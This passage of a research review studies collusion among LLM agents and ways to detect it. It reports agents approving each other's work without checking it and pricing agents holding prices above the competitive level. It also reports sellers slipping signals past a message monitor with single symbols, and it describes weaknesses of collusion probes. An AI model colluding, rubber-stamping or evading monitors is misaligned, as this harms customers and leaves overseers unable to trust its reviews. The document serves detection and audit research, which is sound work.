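An agent that copied its partner's previous verdict would accept in the first episode and reject in the next four, for an acceptance rate of 20 percent. All three models stayed well above that. DeepSeek's rate hardly changed, which looks like a habit that no longer depends on the partner.

The other two models accepted less often, each in 12 of 15 histories. The partner's behaviour may therefore account for up to about a sixth of GPT-6-Luna's acceptances and 44 percent of Gemini's. But the agents were not necessarily withholding a favour. The new partners insisted on complete logs, which may have reminded the old agents of the rule.

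This test has a weakness, because when the reward stopped, the agents also lost the feedback from which they could work out their partner's verdict. The remaining agent may not have known that the new partner was rejecting its work, so even an agent that traded favours might have kept accepting. When the reward continued, the agents did get this feedback, and the remaining agents accepted 75, 99 and 81 percent of the time, but accepting then benefited them whatever the partner did.

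Other results are evidence against an exchange of favours, at least for GPT-6-Luna. Cahyono told some of its agents that they had a new partner with no memory of earlier episodes. An agent that kept track of favours should have treated the new partner differently, but these agents still accepted 73 percent of the time, and none mentioned the replacement when explaining a verdict.

In one test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent its complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly said "no", but no agent lied in 60 answers. In another test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." Colluding agents accepted only 2 of 27 faulty pieces of work after this request. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the game's rules both agents would have lost 10 points for a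 wrong acceptance, so accepting would not have benefited the partner.

These results suggest a learned habit more than a trade, most clearly for DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna. Gemini's large drop makes this interpretation less certain for Gemini. A cleaner experiment would show each agent its partner's verdicts, and each acceptance would take 2 points from the giver and add 10 to the receiver's score. Researchers could then give half the agents a new partner that always rejects and the other half a new partner that always accepts. Because both partners would be strangers, a difference between the halves would show how much the agents respond to what they get back.

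An organisation can look for similar evidence when staff change. If A has been approving B's work without checking it and B leaves, the organisation can see whether A checks the work of B's successor. If A still doesn't check, A is probably careless or overworked. If A starts to check properly, A may have been doing B a favour, though A may instead have had good reason to trust B.

### Training agents to require evidence

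Luo and colleagues tried to remove the habit by training the agents themselves. They first show why it is not enough to reward correct verdicts and penalise the approval of faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log does better to reject only when

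λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when p is 0.87, and 36 when p is 0.95. The better the agents are at the task, the larger the penalty must be to stop them from approving each other's work unread.

Their method, PROVE, makes the reward depend on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
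| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is now the better choice whenever the log is missing, however good the partner is. The training also rewards each agent for doing its own task correctly. In a shorter comparison without this reward, the agents colluded more and did worse at their own tasks.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it for ten episodes on tasks it had not seen. The agents still received the original points and feedback during the test.

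| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks completed correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Acceptance once the complete log arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The first two rows come from runs in which the log could not fit. The last row comes from runs in which it could, and shows that the agents had not simply learned to reject everything. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent still accepted without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 69 percent for its partner. A company could therefore benefit from training its own reviewing agent even if it does not control the other side's agent.

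The results were less complete when the agents could send full logs. A third of the trained agents' verdicts still accepted work without a verbatim copy of the log, down from 47.5 percent. However, many of those verdicts followed a log that was reformatted or nearly complete.

All these tests used the same game. The method also needs a rule that a computer can check, such as whether the full log arrived. It would suit a requirement that code pass its tests before anyone approves it. It would suit conference reviewing less well, because reviewers have to judge whether a paper is good, and a member of a collusion ring can read every page and still recommend a weak one.

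## Testing for restraint between pricing algorithms

A firm can do a rival a favour by not undercutting it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market to show how much this can be worth. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. A firm that charges less than the others takes some, but not all, of their customers. If the firms compete, each charges 1.33, whereas a monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05.

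| | Profit of one firm | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All four charge 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One firm cuts its price to 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| All four compete | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A firm that keeps its price at 2.05 instead of cutting it earns 0.14 less that period, and each of its three rivals earns 0.12 more. This is a form of abstention, like staying out of an auction. When all four firms hold back equally, the favours cancel out and customers pay for the firms' gains. Value moves between firms only when some hold back more than others.

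The threat of a price cut can sustain the high price. Suppose the other firms would respond to a cut by competing from then on. The firm that cuts gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period, so the cut does not pay if

0.12 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.14,

which means a δ of at least about 0.54. Software that changes prices every day easily meets this, because a day's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit. It is harder for the firms to settle on a high price, and to punish cuts, without an agreement.

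### Early evidence from learning algorithms

Calvano and co-authors (2020) studied simple pricing algorithms that use Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each one in each situation. Lee recounts that two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and both then returned to the high price.

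Other researchers dispute what this means. Some found that similar prices can arise because the programs stop experimenting too early to learn that a lower price would earn more. Q-learning also needs a long and costly training period, so firms are less likely to use it in this form.

Assad and co-authors (2024) studied prices at German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is better evidence of harm than a simulation, because real drivers paid the higher prices. However, the margins alone do not show whether either station's software punished price cuts, or whether one station gained at the other's expense.

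### What LLM agents do with prices

LLM agents need no special training to set prices, so firms can adopt them more easily. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects agents to meet more often in markets and other shared systems, and thinks their interactions with each other could eventually outnumber those that involve people. It also says that how this will look at scale is very uncertain.

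In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents still charged more than the competitive price.

Small changes in the instructions affected pricing. One version repeated that profit came first, and the agents earned close to the monopoly profit. Another pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A third version added that early profits are better than late ones. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction did not specify how much to discount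 later profits, so this is only weak evidence that patience does not matter.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

To find out why prices stayed high, researchers returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change is about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup, so planning to avoid price wars explains some of the restraint, but this test does not show that it explains most of it.

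*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near the monopoly level to fully competitive across different set-ups. Some of the competitive results came from agents that saw summaries of past prices instead of the full history. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, found that automatically revising agents' shared instructions made their collusion steadier without significantly raising total profit.

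High prices do not always benefit sellers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents, could change their offers in each of 30 rounds. Each seller had a cost of $80 per unit and each buyer valued a unit at $100, so the competitive price was $90.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
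|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot exchange messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can exchange messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the boss to keep margins high | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices but earned less, because they made fewer sales. The difference in profit is imprecisely estimated and could be due to chance. Monitoring lowered prices, but not when the boss also threatened to shut down agents with poor margins. After the monitor restricted messages to five characters, some sellers kept signalling with single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

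### Who holds the price up and who collects

Most of these experiments give every seller the same model or do not measure how profits differ between sellers. Fish and colleagues ran one test in which the two agents had different instructions, and the agent that charged more earned less than its rival.

Lee studied this in the four-firm market, using the cheapest models from four providers with their reasoning set to the minimum. The firms could not communicate. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. The last column is the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms captured, where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit.

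| Model used by all four firms | Average price | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |

In mixed markets, two firms used one model and two used another. The next table compares the two pairs' earnings. The lead is the difference, in percentage points, between the two models' shares of the gain.

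| Pair | Average prices | Model that earned more | Lead | Runs ahead, tied, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.85 and 1.79 | DeepSeek | 28 | 14, 5, 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.59 and 1.53 | DeepSeek | 12 | 10, 7, 3 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.09 and 2.07 | Claude | 7 | 6, 14, 0 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.05 and 2.07 | Gemini | 35 | 15, 1, 4 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.50 and 1.60 | Claude | 57 | 18, 1, 1 |
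| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.47 and 1.63 | DeepSeek | 74 | 14, 1, 5 |

Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest typical opening price, and then lowered its price. After about 30 periods, it mostly stopped changing it. From then on, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini firm, that firm cut its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. DeepSeek could therefore stay a few cents below Gemini and take more of the customers.

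This is the clearest measurement of a transfer between rival pricing agents. However, the gap in profits doesn't measure the size of the favour, which depends on what a Gemini firm would have earned if it had matched the lower price. We can calculate this with Lee's demand formula by using the average prices and assuming that the other three firms keep their prices the same.

| | One Gemini firm stays at 1.85 | It matches 1.79 | Effect of staying |
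|---|---|---|---|
| That firm's profit | 0.167 | 0.187 | −0.020 |
| The other Gemini firm's profit | 0.167 | 0.159 | +0.008 |
| Each DeepSeek firm's profit | 0.197 | 0.187 | +0.010 |
| Customers' benefit | 0.557 | 0.570 | −0.013 |

Each period, the firm gives up 0.020 and its three rivals together gain 0.028. This fits the definition of an implicit transfer but not of an exchange, because DeepSeek almost never fell behind and so gave little back. Gemini's restraint may also have served its own interest, since DeepSeek might have responded to a lower price from Gemini by cutting its own price again.

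Most of DeepSeek's extra profit came from customers. DeepSeek captured 24 percent of the possible gain in its own markets and 87 percent alongside Gemini. Gemini's share of the possible gain fell only from 72 to 59 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5 nano lost to every partner because it timed its prices poorly. Its price kept drifting, and it tended to be higher than its rivals' prices just after they had cut them and lower just after they had raised them. An investigator who looked only at profits might mistake this for generosity.

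The ranking may not hold elsewhere. When all four models shared a market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. The experiment also used only one set of instructions, and Lee expects the ranking to change as providers release new models.

### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

The simplest test asks how far prices are above the competitive level:

price index = (actual price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

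The index is 0 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 1 at the monopoly price of 2.05. In the market that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, the average price was 1.82, so the index was (1.82 − 1.33) / (2.05 − 1.33), or about 0.68.

An outsider rarely knows the competitive price, because it depends on the firms' costs and on how customers respond to prices. The outsider can instead use a comparison over time, as in the study of German petrol stations.

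Even with a perfect benchmark, a high price does not show that anyone is colluding. The four GPT-5 nano firms charged well above the monopoly price but earned less than they would have under competition. An index based on profit would make the same market look competitive, so it makes sense to calculate both a price index and a profit index.

An agent may also follow a fixed rule that happens to give a suspicious price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, check for this by changing the currency. If every price and cost becomes ten times as large, a strategic agent should charge ten times as much, and the index should stay the same. One small model had learned to add about 0.5 to its cost, whatever the currency. With a cost of 1, it charged 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47. With a cost of 10, it charged 10.50 when the competitive price was 14.7, and its index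 fell to −0.94.

### Regret audits

A regret audit asks whether a seller could have earned more by changing its own prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a version that uses only one seller's records. For each price the seller used, the auditor looks at all the periods when it charged that price and finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those periods. The average gain from the best replacements is the seller's calibrated regret:

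regret = (1/T) × max Σ [profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price]

T is the number of periods, and the maximum is over every rule that replaces each price with another while rivals' prices stay the same. If all four firms in Lee's market always charge 2.05, each could have earned 0.34 instead of 0.20 by charging 1.50, so each firm's regret is at least 0.14 per period. A firm that doesn't undercut its rivals because it fears a price war therefore has high regret, even if its restraint is sensible.

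The seller's records cover only its sales at the prices it charged. To let an auditor estimate what it would have earned at other prices, the software can sometimes choose a price at random and record the probability of choosing it. If it charges 1.50 in 2 percent of periods, the auditor counts the profit from each of those periods 50 times. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), relaxes the original requirement that the software give every possible price some chance of being used.

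One advantage of this audit is that any seller can pass it by pricing well, whatever its rivals do. Sellers can also react to the same news without failing. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, because demand is higher then.

The main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt by asking whether any plausible cost would justify its prices. In Lee's market, a firm with a cost of about 1.75 would do best to charge 2.05 when its rivals do. A firm whose true cost is 1 could therefore charge 2.05 and pass if the auditor considered a cost of 1.75 plausible. If the auditor could rule out any cost above 1.20, the firm's regret would be at least about 0.08, and the firm would fail given enough data. The follow-up's experiments confirm that an auditor who knows very little about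 costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

A seller can also fail the test without colluding. The GPT-5 nano firms could have earned more by charging less, but this looks like poor pricing rather than a favour to anyone. Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators may want to rule out such algorithms anyway. That may be reasonable for a pricing rule, but an investigator needs further evidence to prove collusion.

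### Forcing a price cut

To find out whether rivals punish a price cut, an investigator can make one agent cut its price and watch. Tran and Yu do this with copies of a running market:

1. Save the market and its agents, then make a copy.
2. In the copy, force one agent to cut its price for one period, for example from 1.81 to 1.63.
3. Let both versions continue with the same random draws, and compare the other agent's prices. If it charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, meaning that it matched the whole cut.
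4. Compare this with an agent that cares only about current profit. Such an agent also lowers its price after a rival's cut, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut in this market.
5. Check whether the cut paid off for the agent that made it.

The test was also run on agents that could not be colluding, such as those told to care only about the current period, to see whether it gives false alarms. It was then run on agents known to punish, to see whether it misses real punishment.

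The table shows results for pairs of agents in a two-firm pricing game. Qwen3-0.6B is a small open model that the researchers trained in several ways. The rows for trained models come from the first training run of each kind.

| Agent | Price index | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
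| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercut it | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, with the instructions from Fish and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The Q-learning result supports Calvano and co-authors' claim that their programs punished price cuts. But in a simulated financial market, Q-learning traders restrained their trading almost as much as a cartel would, without responding to each other. Whether Q-learning programs that show restraint are colluding can therefore depend on the market.

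Prices alone don't distinguish the pairs in the fourth and fifth rows. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so a benchmark test would give them the same result. The model trained against a copying rival had learned not to undercut, but did nothing when its partner did. The model trained against an undercutting rival had learned to match each cut, which also punished its own copies when they cut, so only the second pair could defend its high price.

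Even that defence was weak, because a price cut of up to 5 percent was still profitable, though a cut of 20 percent was not. Only four of the nine models trained this way both kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

GPT-5.2 also matched price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. So a model can punish price cuts without managing to collude.

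These results cast doubt on two easier tests. The first is whether an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues found this pattern and interpreted it as consistent with reward and punishment, but Tran and Yu also found it in an agent told to consider only current profit, which had no reason to punish. The second test is whether agents write about punishment. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but of those that Tran and Yu tested without telling them to punish, only GPT-5.2 clearly retaliated.

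The forced cut lasts one period, so it can miss an agent that punishes only long or large cuts. The investigator also needs a copy of the market and the agents. With models that run on a provider's servers, two identical copies often gave different answers, which made the results less precise. Nobody can copy a human manager, but an investigator could compare markets where one firm cut its price with similar markets where it did not. Most of the training experiments used very small models, and larger ones might learn to punish more effectively.

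### Agents that run on the same model

Rival firms may use the same model without knowing it. Their agents could then make similar choices even if they never communicate or respond to each other.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this in simulated auctions with 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three sets of instructions and removed the part of each bid that the item's features could explain. What remained of the bids had an average correlation of +0.053 between two agents on the same model, with a margin of error from 0.030 to 0.078, and +0.0001 between agents on different models.

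The first figure, a correlation of 0.053, is clearly above zero but very small. The unexplained part of one agent's bids accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in the other's. The correlation also depends on how well the auditor controls for the item's features. When Xu and colleagues controlled for only two of the six, it roughly doubled to 0.110, because both agents were reacting to the features left out.

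Lawful bidders in a real market can be far more alike than two agents on the same model. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of honest pairs, a test would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. The average correlation for two agents on the same model is about a tenth of the lower figure. More data would not lower the threshold, because the honest pairs really are that similar.

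One reason is that a single operator can lawfully bid under several names. Xu and colleagues traced 40 names to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of names more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration, so it makes sense to check ownership first, as with tenders.

An audit that examines one agent at a time, such as a benchmark test or a regret audit of a single seller, cannot detect dependence between agents. If two fair coins always land the same way up, each still shows heads half the time, so watching only one coin won't reveal the connection. The investigator has to compare agents with each other, as the mutual-information test does, and then ask whether the similarity benefited anyone.

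### Which test answers which question

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prices against a benchmark | Customers pay more than they would under competition | Whether the cause is strategy, a fixed rule or a mistake |
| Regret audit | A seller passed up profit | Whether it did so for a rival's benefit |
| Forced price cut | Rivals punish a firm that undercuts them | Who gains most from the high price |
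| Correlation between agents | Their choices are not independent | Whether anyone gained |
| Profits at the actual price and at a lower one | Who gave up how much, and who received it | Whether anyone returned the favour |

Only the last test shows who transferred value to whom. It requires estimating how customers respond to prices, which a platform with sales records for every seller could do more easily than an outsider.

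To look for an exchange of favours, the investigator can repeat the calculation for every period and check whether the firms take turns charging the higher price. Firm A might charge a little more than firm B for a month and lose customers to it, and firm B might do the same for firm A the next month. Seasonal costs could also produce this pattern, so the investigator should check whether the firms still alternate when their costs stay the same.

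## Deciding whether a suspicious pattern is collusion

None of these tests proves collusion on its own. How strongly a flag suggests collusion depends on how often honest agents produce the same pattern and how common collusion is.

### How many flagged pairs are guilty

Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of agents collude, and an investigator can choose between two screens. The looser one flags 80 percent of colluding pairs and 5 percent of honest ones. The stricter one flags 60 percent of colluding pairs and 0.5 percent of honest ones.

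| | Looser screen | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Honest pairs flagged | about 50 | about 5 |
| Total flagged | about 58 | about 11 |
| Share of flagged pairs that collude | 14% | 55% |

The looser screen finds two more colluding pairs but also flags about 45 more honest ones, so the investigator examines about 23 extra pairs for each extra colluding pair. That is worthwhile if the next check is quick and harmless, such as looking up who owns two firms. The stricter screen is better if each check takes months of interviews or damages people's reputations. A flag from either screen is not enough to justify punishing anyone, since even with the stricter screen, 45 percent of flagged pairs are honest.

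The results also depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all pairs that collude.

| Base rate | Guilty share, looser screen | Guilty share, stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 55% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 93% |

Investigators rarely know the base rate of collusion, because they only know about the colluders they have caught. They can estimate it by examining randomly chosen pairs of agents as well as the flagged ones.

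The same calculation works for any piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (share of colluding pairs that show it / share of honest pairs that show it)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. For the looser screen it is 80/5, or 16, which turns odds of 10 to 990 into 160 to 990, a probability of 14 percent. For the stricter screen it is 120.

### Innocent explanations

Further evidence helps only if honest agents are less likely than colluding ones to produce it. The table lists common innocent explanations, each with an observation that would support it over an exchange of favours.

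| Explanation | What the investigator sees | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A keeps losing to B | A loses as often to others who are as good as B, whether or not the win matters more to them |
| Lower costs | B keeps winning contracts that A bids on | B wins similar contracts as often when A stays out |
| Specialisation | A sends B most of its work of one kind | Others with no ties to B also choose it for that work |
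| Friendship | A helps B at its own expense | A keeps helping after B stops doing anything in return |
| Shared information | A and B change their prices together | Other firms that received the same news changed theirs too |
| Common ownership | A always loses to B and gets nothing back | Company records show that the same people profit either way |

Friendship is the hardest of these to rule out. Friends often help each other without keeping count, so their record can look like an exchange. If the rules forbid any favour that harms someone else, the investigator doesn't need to distinguish friendship from exchange.

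Firms with a common owner may still break the rules if they pose as competitors. Similar bids are weak evidence of an agreement, since lawful bidders on Ethereum were often far more alike than two agents running on the same model.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A firm with low costs can also belong to a cartel, so finding that B is efficient does not rule out collusion. It helps to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at new data, because almost any result can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

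### An order for further checks

It makes sense to start with checks that use existing records and don't warn the suspects.

1. **Does the pattern depend on the partner?** A firm that loses to everyone is probably weak. If it loses only to B, and B does not beat similar firms as easily, the investigator has a reason to continue.
2. **Is the favour repaid?** Sumo wrestlers often repaid a win at the next meeting, but others fixed bouts in ways that left no such pattern, so its absence proves little.
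3. **Does the pattern fade under scrutiny?** This is weaker evidence, since honest people also behave differently when someone is watching. A reviewer who hears about an inquiry may become stricter with everybody, so the investigator should compare the suspected pair with others who heard the same news.
4. **Is there direct evidence?** Messages written at the time are usually better than later testimony, especially from a witness who gets a lighter punishment for naming others.

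The first three checks could add up as follows for a pair that the looser screen has flagged. The likelihood ratios are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the pair colludes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| The looser screen flags the pair | 16 | 14% |
| The pattern depends on the partner | 5 | 45% |
| The favour is repaid | 4 | 76% |
| The pattern fades under scrutiny | 2 | 87% |

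Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know whether the pair colludes. Two close friends could easily treat each other differently from other partners and also steadily return each other's favours. Counting these as independent evidence would exaggerate the case against them.

### The case of Sōkokurai

The sumo scandal of 2011 shows that an organisation's reliance on testimony can lead to a lawsuit. After police found text messages about match fixing, the Japan Sumo Association had to decide who else was involved. Sōkokurai, one of the wrestlers it expelled, sued to get his job back. The judgment is the Tokyo District Court's *地位確認等請求事件* (2013), roughly "claim for confirmation of status".

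Sōkokurai was not among the wrestlers police had identified from the messages. The association's committee widened its inquiry to 92 people, and a wrestler who had admitted fixing bouts said he had sold Sōkokurai a win in May 2010. A go-between said he had arranged several fixed bouts for Sōkokurai but did not say which ones.

Each side used the footage of the bout to support its case. The association argued that the opponent had let Sōkokurai move him into a losing position, and that the opponent had lost the same way in January. Sōkokurai's lawyers argued that he had attacked first, blocked the opponent's attempts to recover and won with his best throw. They added that Sōkokurai had already beaten this opponent, so he had no reason to pay for a win.

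They also attacked the accuser's reliability. He had first said both of his bouts with Sōkokurai were fixed, then only the second, and he had refused to sign a statement. The association had suspended him for two years but told wrestlers who denied everything to retire.

The sumo tests would not have shown whether Sōkokurai's bout was fixed. It took place on day 11, when Duggan and Levitt found no significant excess of wins. His overall record could still have attracted attention, because he had finished with eight wins and seven losses in five of his seven tournaments in the top two divisions. A wrestler with an even chance of winning each bout would do that about 0.4 percent of the time. But those divisions have room for 70 wrestlers, and the chance that at least one of 70 such wrestlers would have that record is about one in four.

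The association told Sōkokurai to retire on 11 April 2011 and fired him three days later when he refused. In March 2013, the court restored his status as a top-division wrestler and awarded him back pay of about ¥1.3 million a month, plus allowances. The court had found no conclusive evidence of misconduct, according to Japan Today (2013), and the association's president apologised.

By then he had missed more than two years of a short career. The association had barred him from living or training at his stable, so he worked out alone in gyms and trained with a rugby team (The Japan Times, 2019). He came back badly unfit and had losing records in his first three tournaments, though he later reached his highest rank.

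Nobody else whom the association forced out ever returned. According to the Japan Times, many of the others also said they were innocent, but saw little point in a lawsuit that would probably last beyond their best years. In court, the association had argued that its witness must be reliable because most of the wrestlers he accused had accepted their punishment, but they may have accepted it because suing seemed pointless.

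### Rerunning an AI agent's decision

An operator can rerun an LLM agent's decision with the other party's identity hidden if it has saved the model, the instructions and everything the agent had seen. Nobody can test a wrestler this way, because he would remember who his opponent was.

Suppose agent A approved faulty code from agent B, which had approved A's code the week before.

1. Restore A to the moment before it made the decision.
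2. Run the decision many times, because the agent's answers can vary.
3. Run it again with the same code, but replace B with a stranger.
4. Bring B back, but delete the record of the favour it did A.

If A approves the code in 40 of 50 runs with B and 22 of 50 with the stranger, the difference is 36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18. A's decision therefore depends on the partner, but A may have learned that B's work is usually good. The fourth step helps separate trust from repayment. If removing the favour from A's memory makes A stricter, but removing an unrelated message of the same length does not, A was probably returning the favour.

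Cahyono's experiment, which replaced the old partner with a new one, is close to this. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* changes the instructions instead, comparing colluding agents with copies that received the same request but honest instructions. Before the agents replied, concepts such as concealment, misrepresentation or remorse appeared in the internal activations of 86 of 100 colluding agents and 33 of 100 honest copies.

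One such reading is weak evidence because it also occurs in the honest copies. The likelihood ratio is only 86/33, or about 2.6, which would raise a 1 percent suspicion to less than 3 percent. Looking at pairs gave stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 9. In 35 of 50 collusive runs, both colluders had one of these concepts and no other agent did, while exactly two agents shared one in 4 of 50 honest runs.

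Reruns need a complete log and the exact model version. An agent may also detect edits to its history, so the investigator should check that harmless edits do not change its decisions.

### What activation probes detect

A probe is a small program that learns to classify a model's internal activations, for example as coming from a colluding or an honest agent. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

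Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which colluders passed information through innocent-looking table talk. For each of four models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. An AI judge that read the conversation and had seen examples from the committee discussions caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs. The probes did worse when agents had started colluding without instructions.

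*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) showed that high scores like these can be misleading. In earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do.

Their main test used 2,500 simulated committee discussions, each with four rounds of messages followed by a vote. Besides ordinary honest groups, it included several kinds that look collusive:

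- agents that coordinated in private for an honest reason
- agents that received the instruction to collude and refused
- agents that openly preferred the colluders' option
- groups under open pressure to choose that option because of its cost.

A probe trained the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its description, could not distinguish them either.

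| Type of agent | Share flagged by the rebuilt detector |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Honest agents that coordinated in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

A probe trained on these honest groups as well caught 86 percent of collusion attempts before the vote, with 1 percent false alarms. But the refusers' instructions included a note saying that they had declined, and the probe could have used that note to tell them apart from colluders. When the researchers reran the model on the same public messages without the instructions or private messages, the AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had also flagged 59 percent of the groups that were told to collude but never did.

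One weakness of the removal test is that the probe was never trained on colluders without their instructions. To study decisions more directly, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the best version of the probe caught only 45 percent of collusion attempts. If 10 of 1,000 groups colluded, about 31 percent of its flags would be correct.

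A detector's score can also depend on whether it is tested before or after the agents vote. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote, without using any model's internals, but it found nothing before the vote. A high score measured afterwards may therefore show only that the detector has access to the result.

A probe can still be useful when an operator cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker slipped it into an agent's input. It may also detect goals that came from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to push the colluders' option without being instructed to, and the probe almost always ranked them above honest agents. But at its original threshold it also flagged 21 to 28 percent of honest groups, so an operator would first have to reset the threshold using honest groups from the new setting.

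These results are discouraging for detecting favours that agents have learned to exchange on their own. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to the game in which two LLM agents learn to approve each other's work, and it did no better than guessing. A simple word-counting program reached 0.89 because those agents openly discussed what they were doing.

### What US law requires

An organiser can forbid favours in its own rules, but under US antitrust law, a pattern of favours or high prices is usually not enough to prove illegal collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, requires an agreement.

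The leading recent decision on pricing software is the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), from one of the federal appeals courts. It explains that parallel conduct, such as several firms raising prices together, can happen when each firm independently does what is best for itself. The person suing can rely entirely on circumstantial evidence, but must add "plus factors" that point to an agreement. The court names three:

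- a motive to conspire
- actions against a firm's own interest
- evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances that the firms would act together.

Measuring how much the giver lost by doing a favour can help establish the second factor. But in a market with few sellers, a firm may keep its price high simply because it expects rivals to match any cut. Courts therefore give less weight to motive and apparent self-sacrifice in such markets. That expectation more easily explains why a firm doesn't start a price war than why it pays a losing bidder far more than the going rate for a subcontract.

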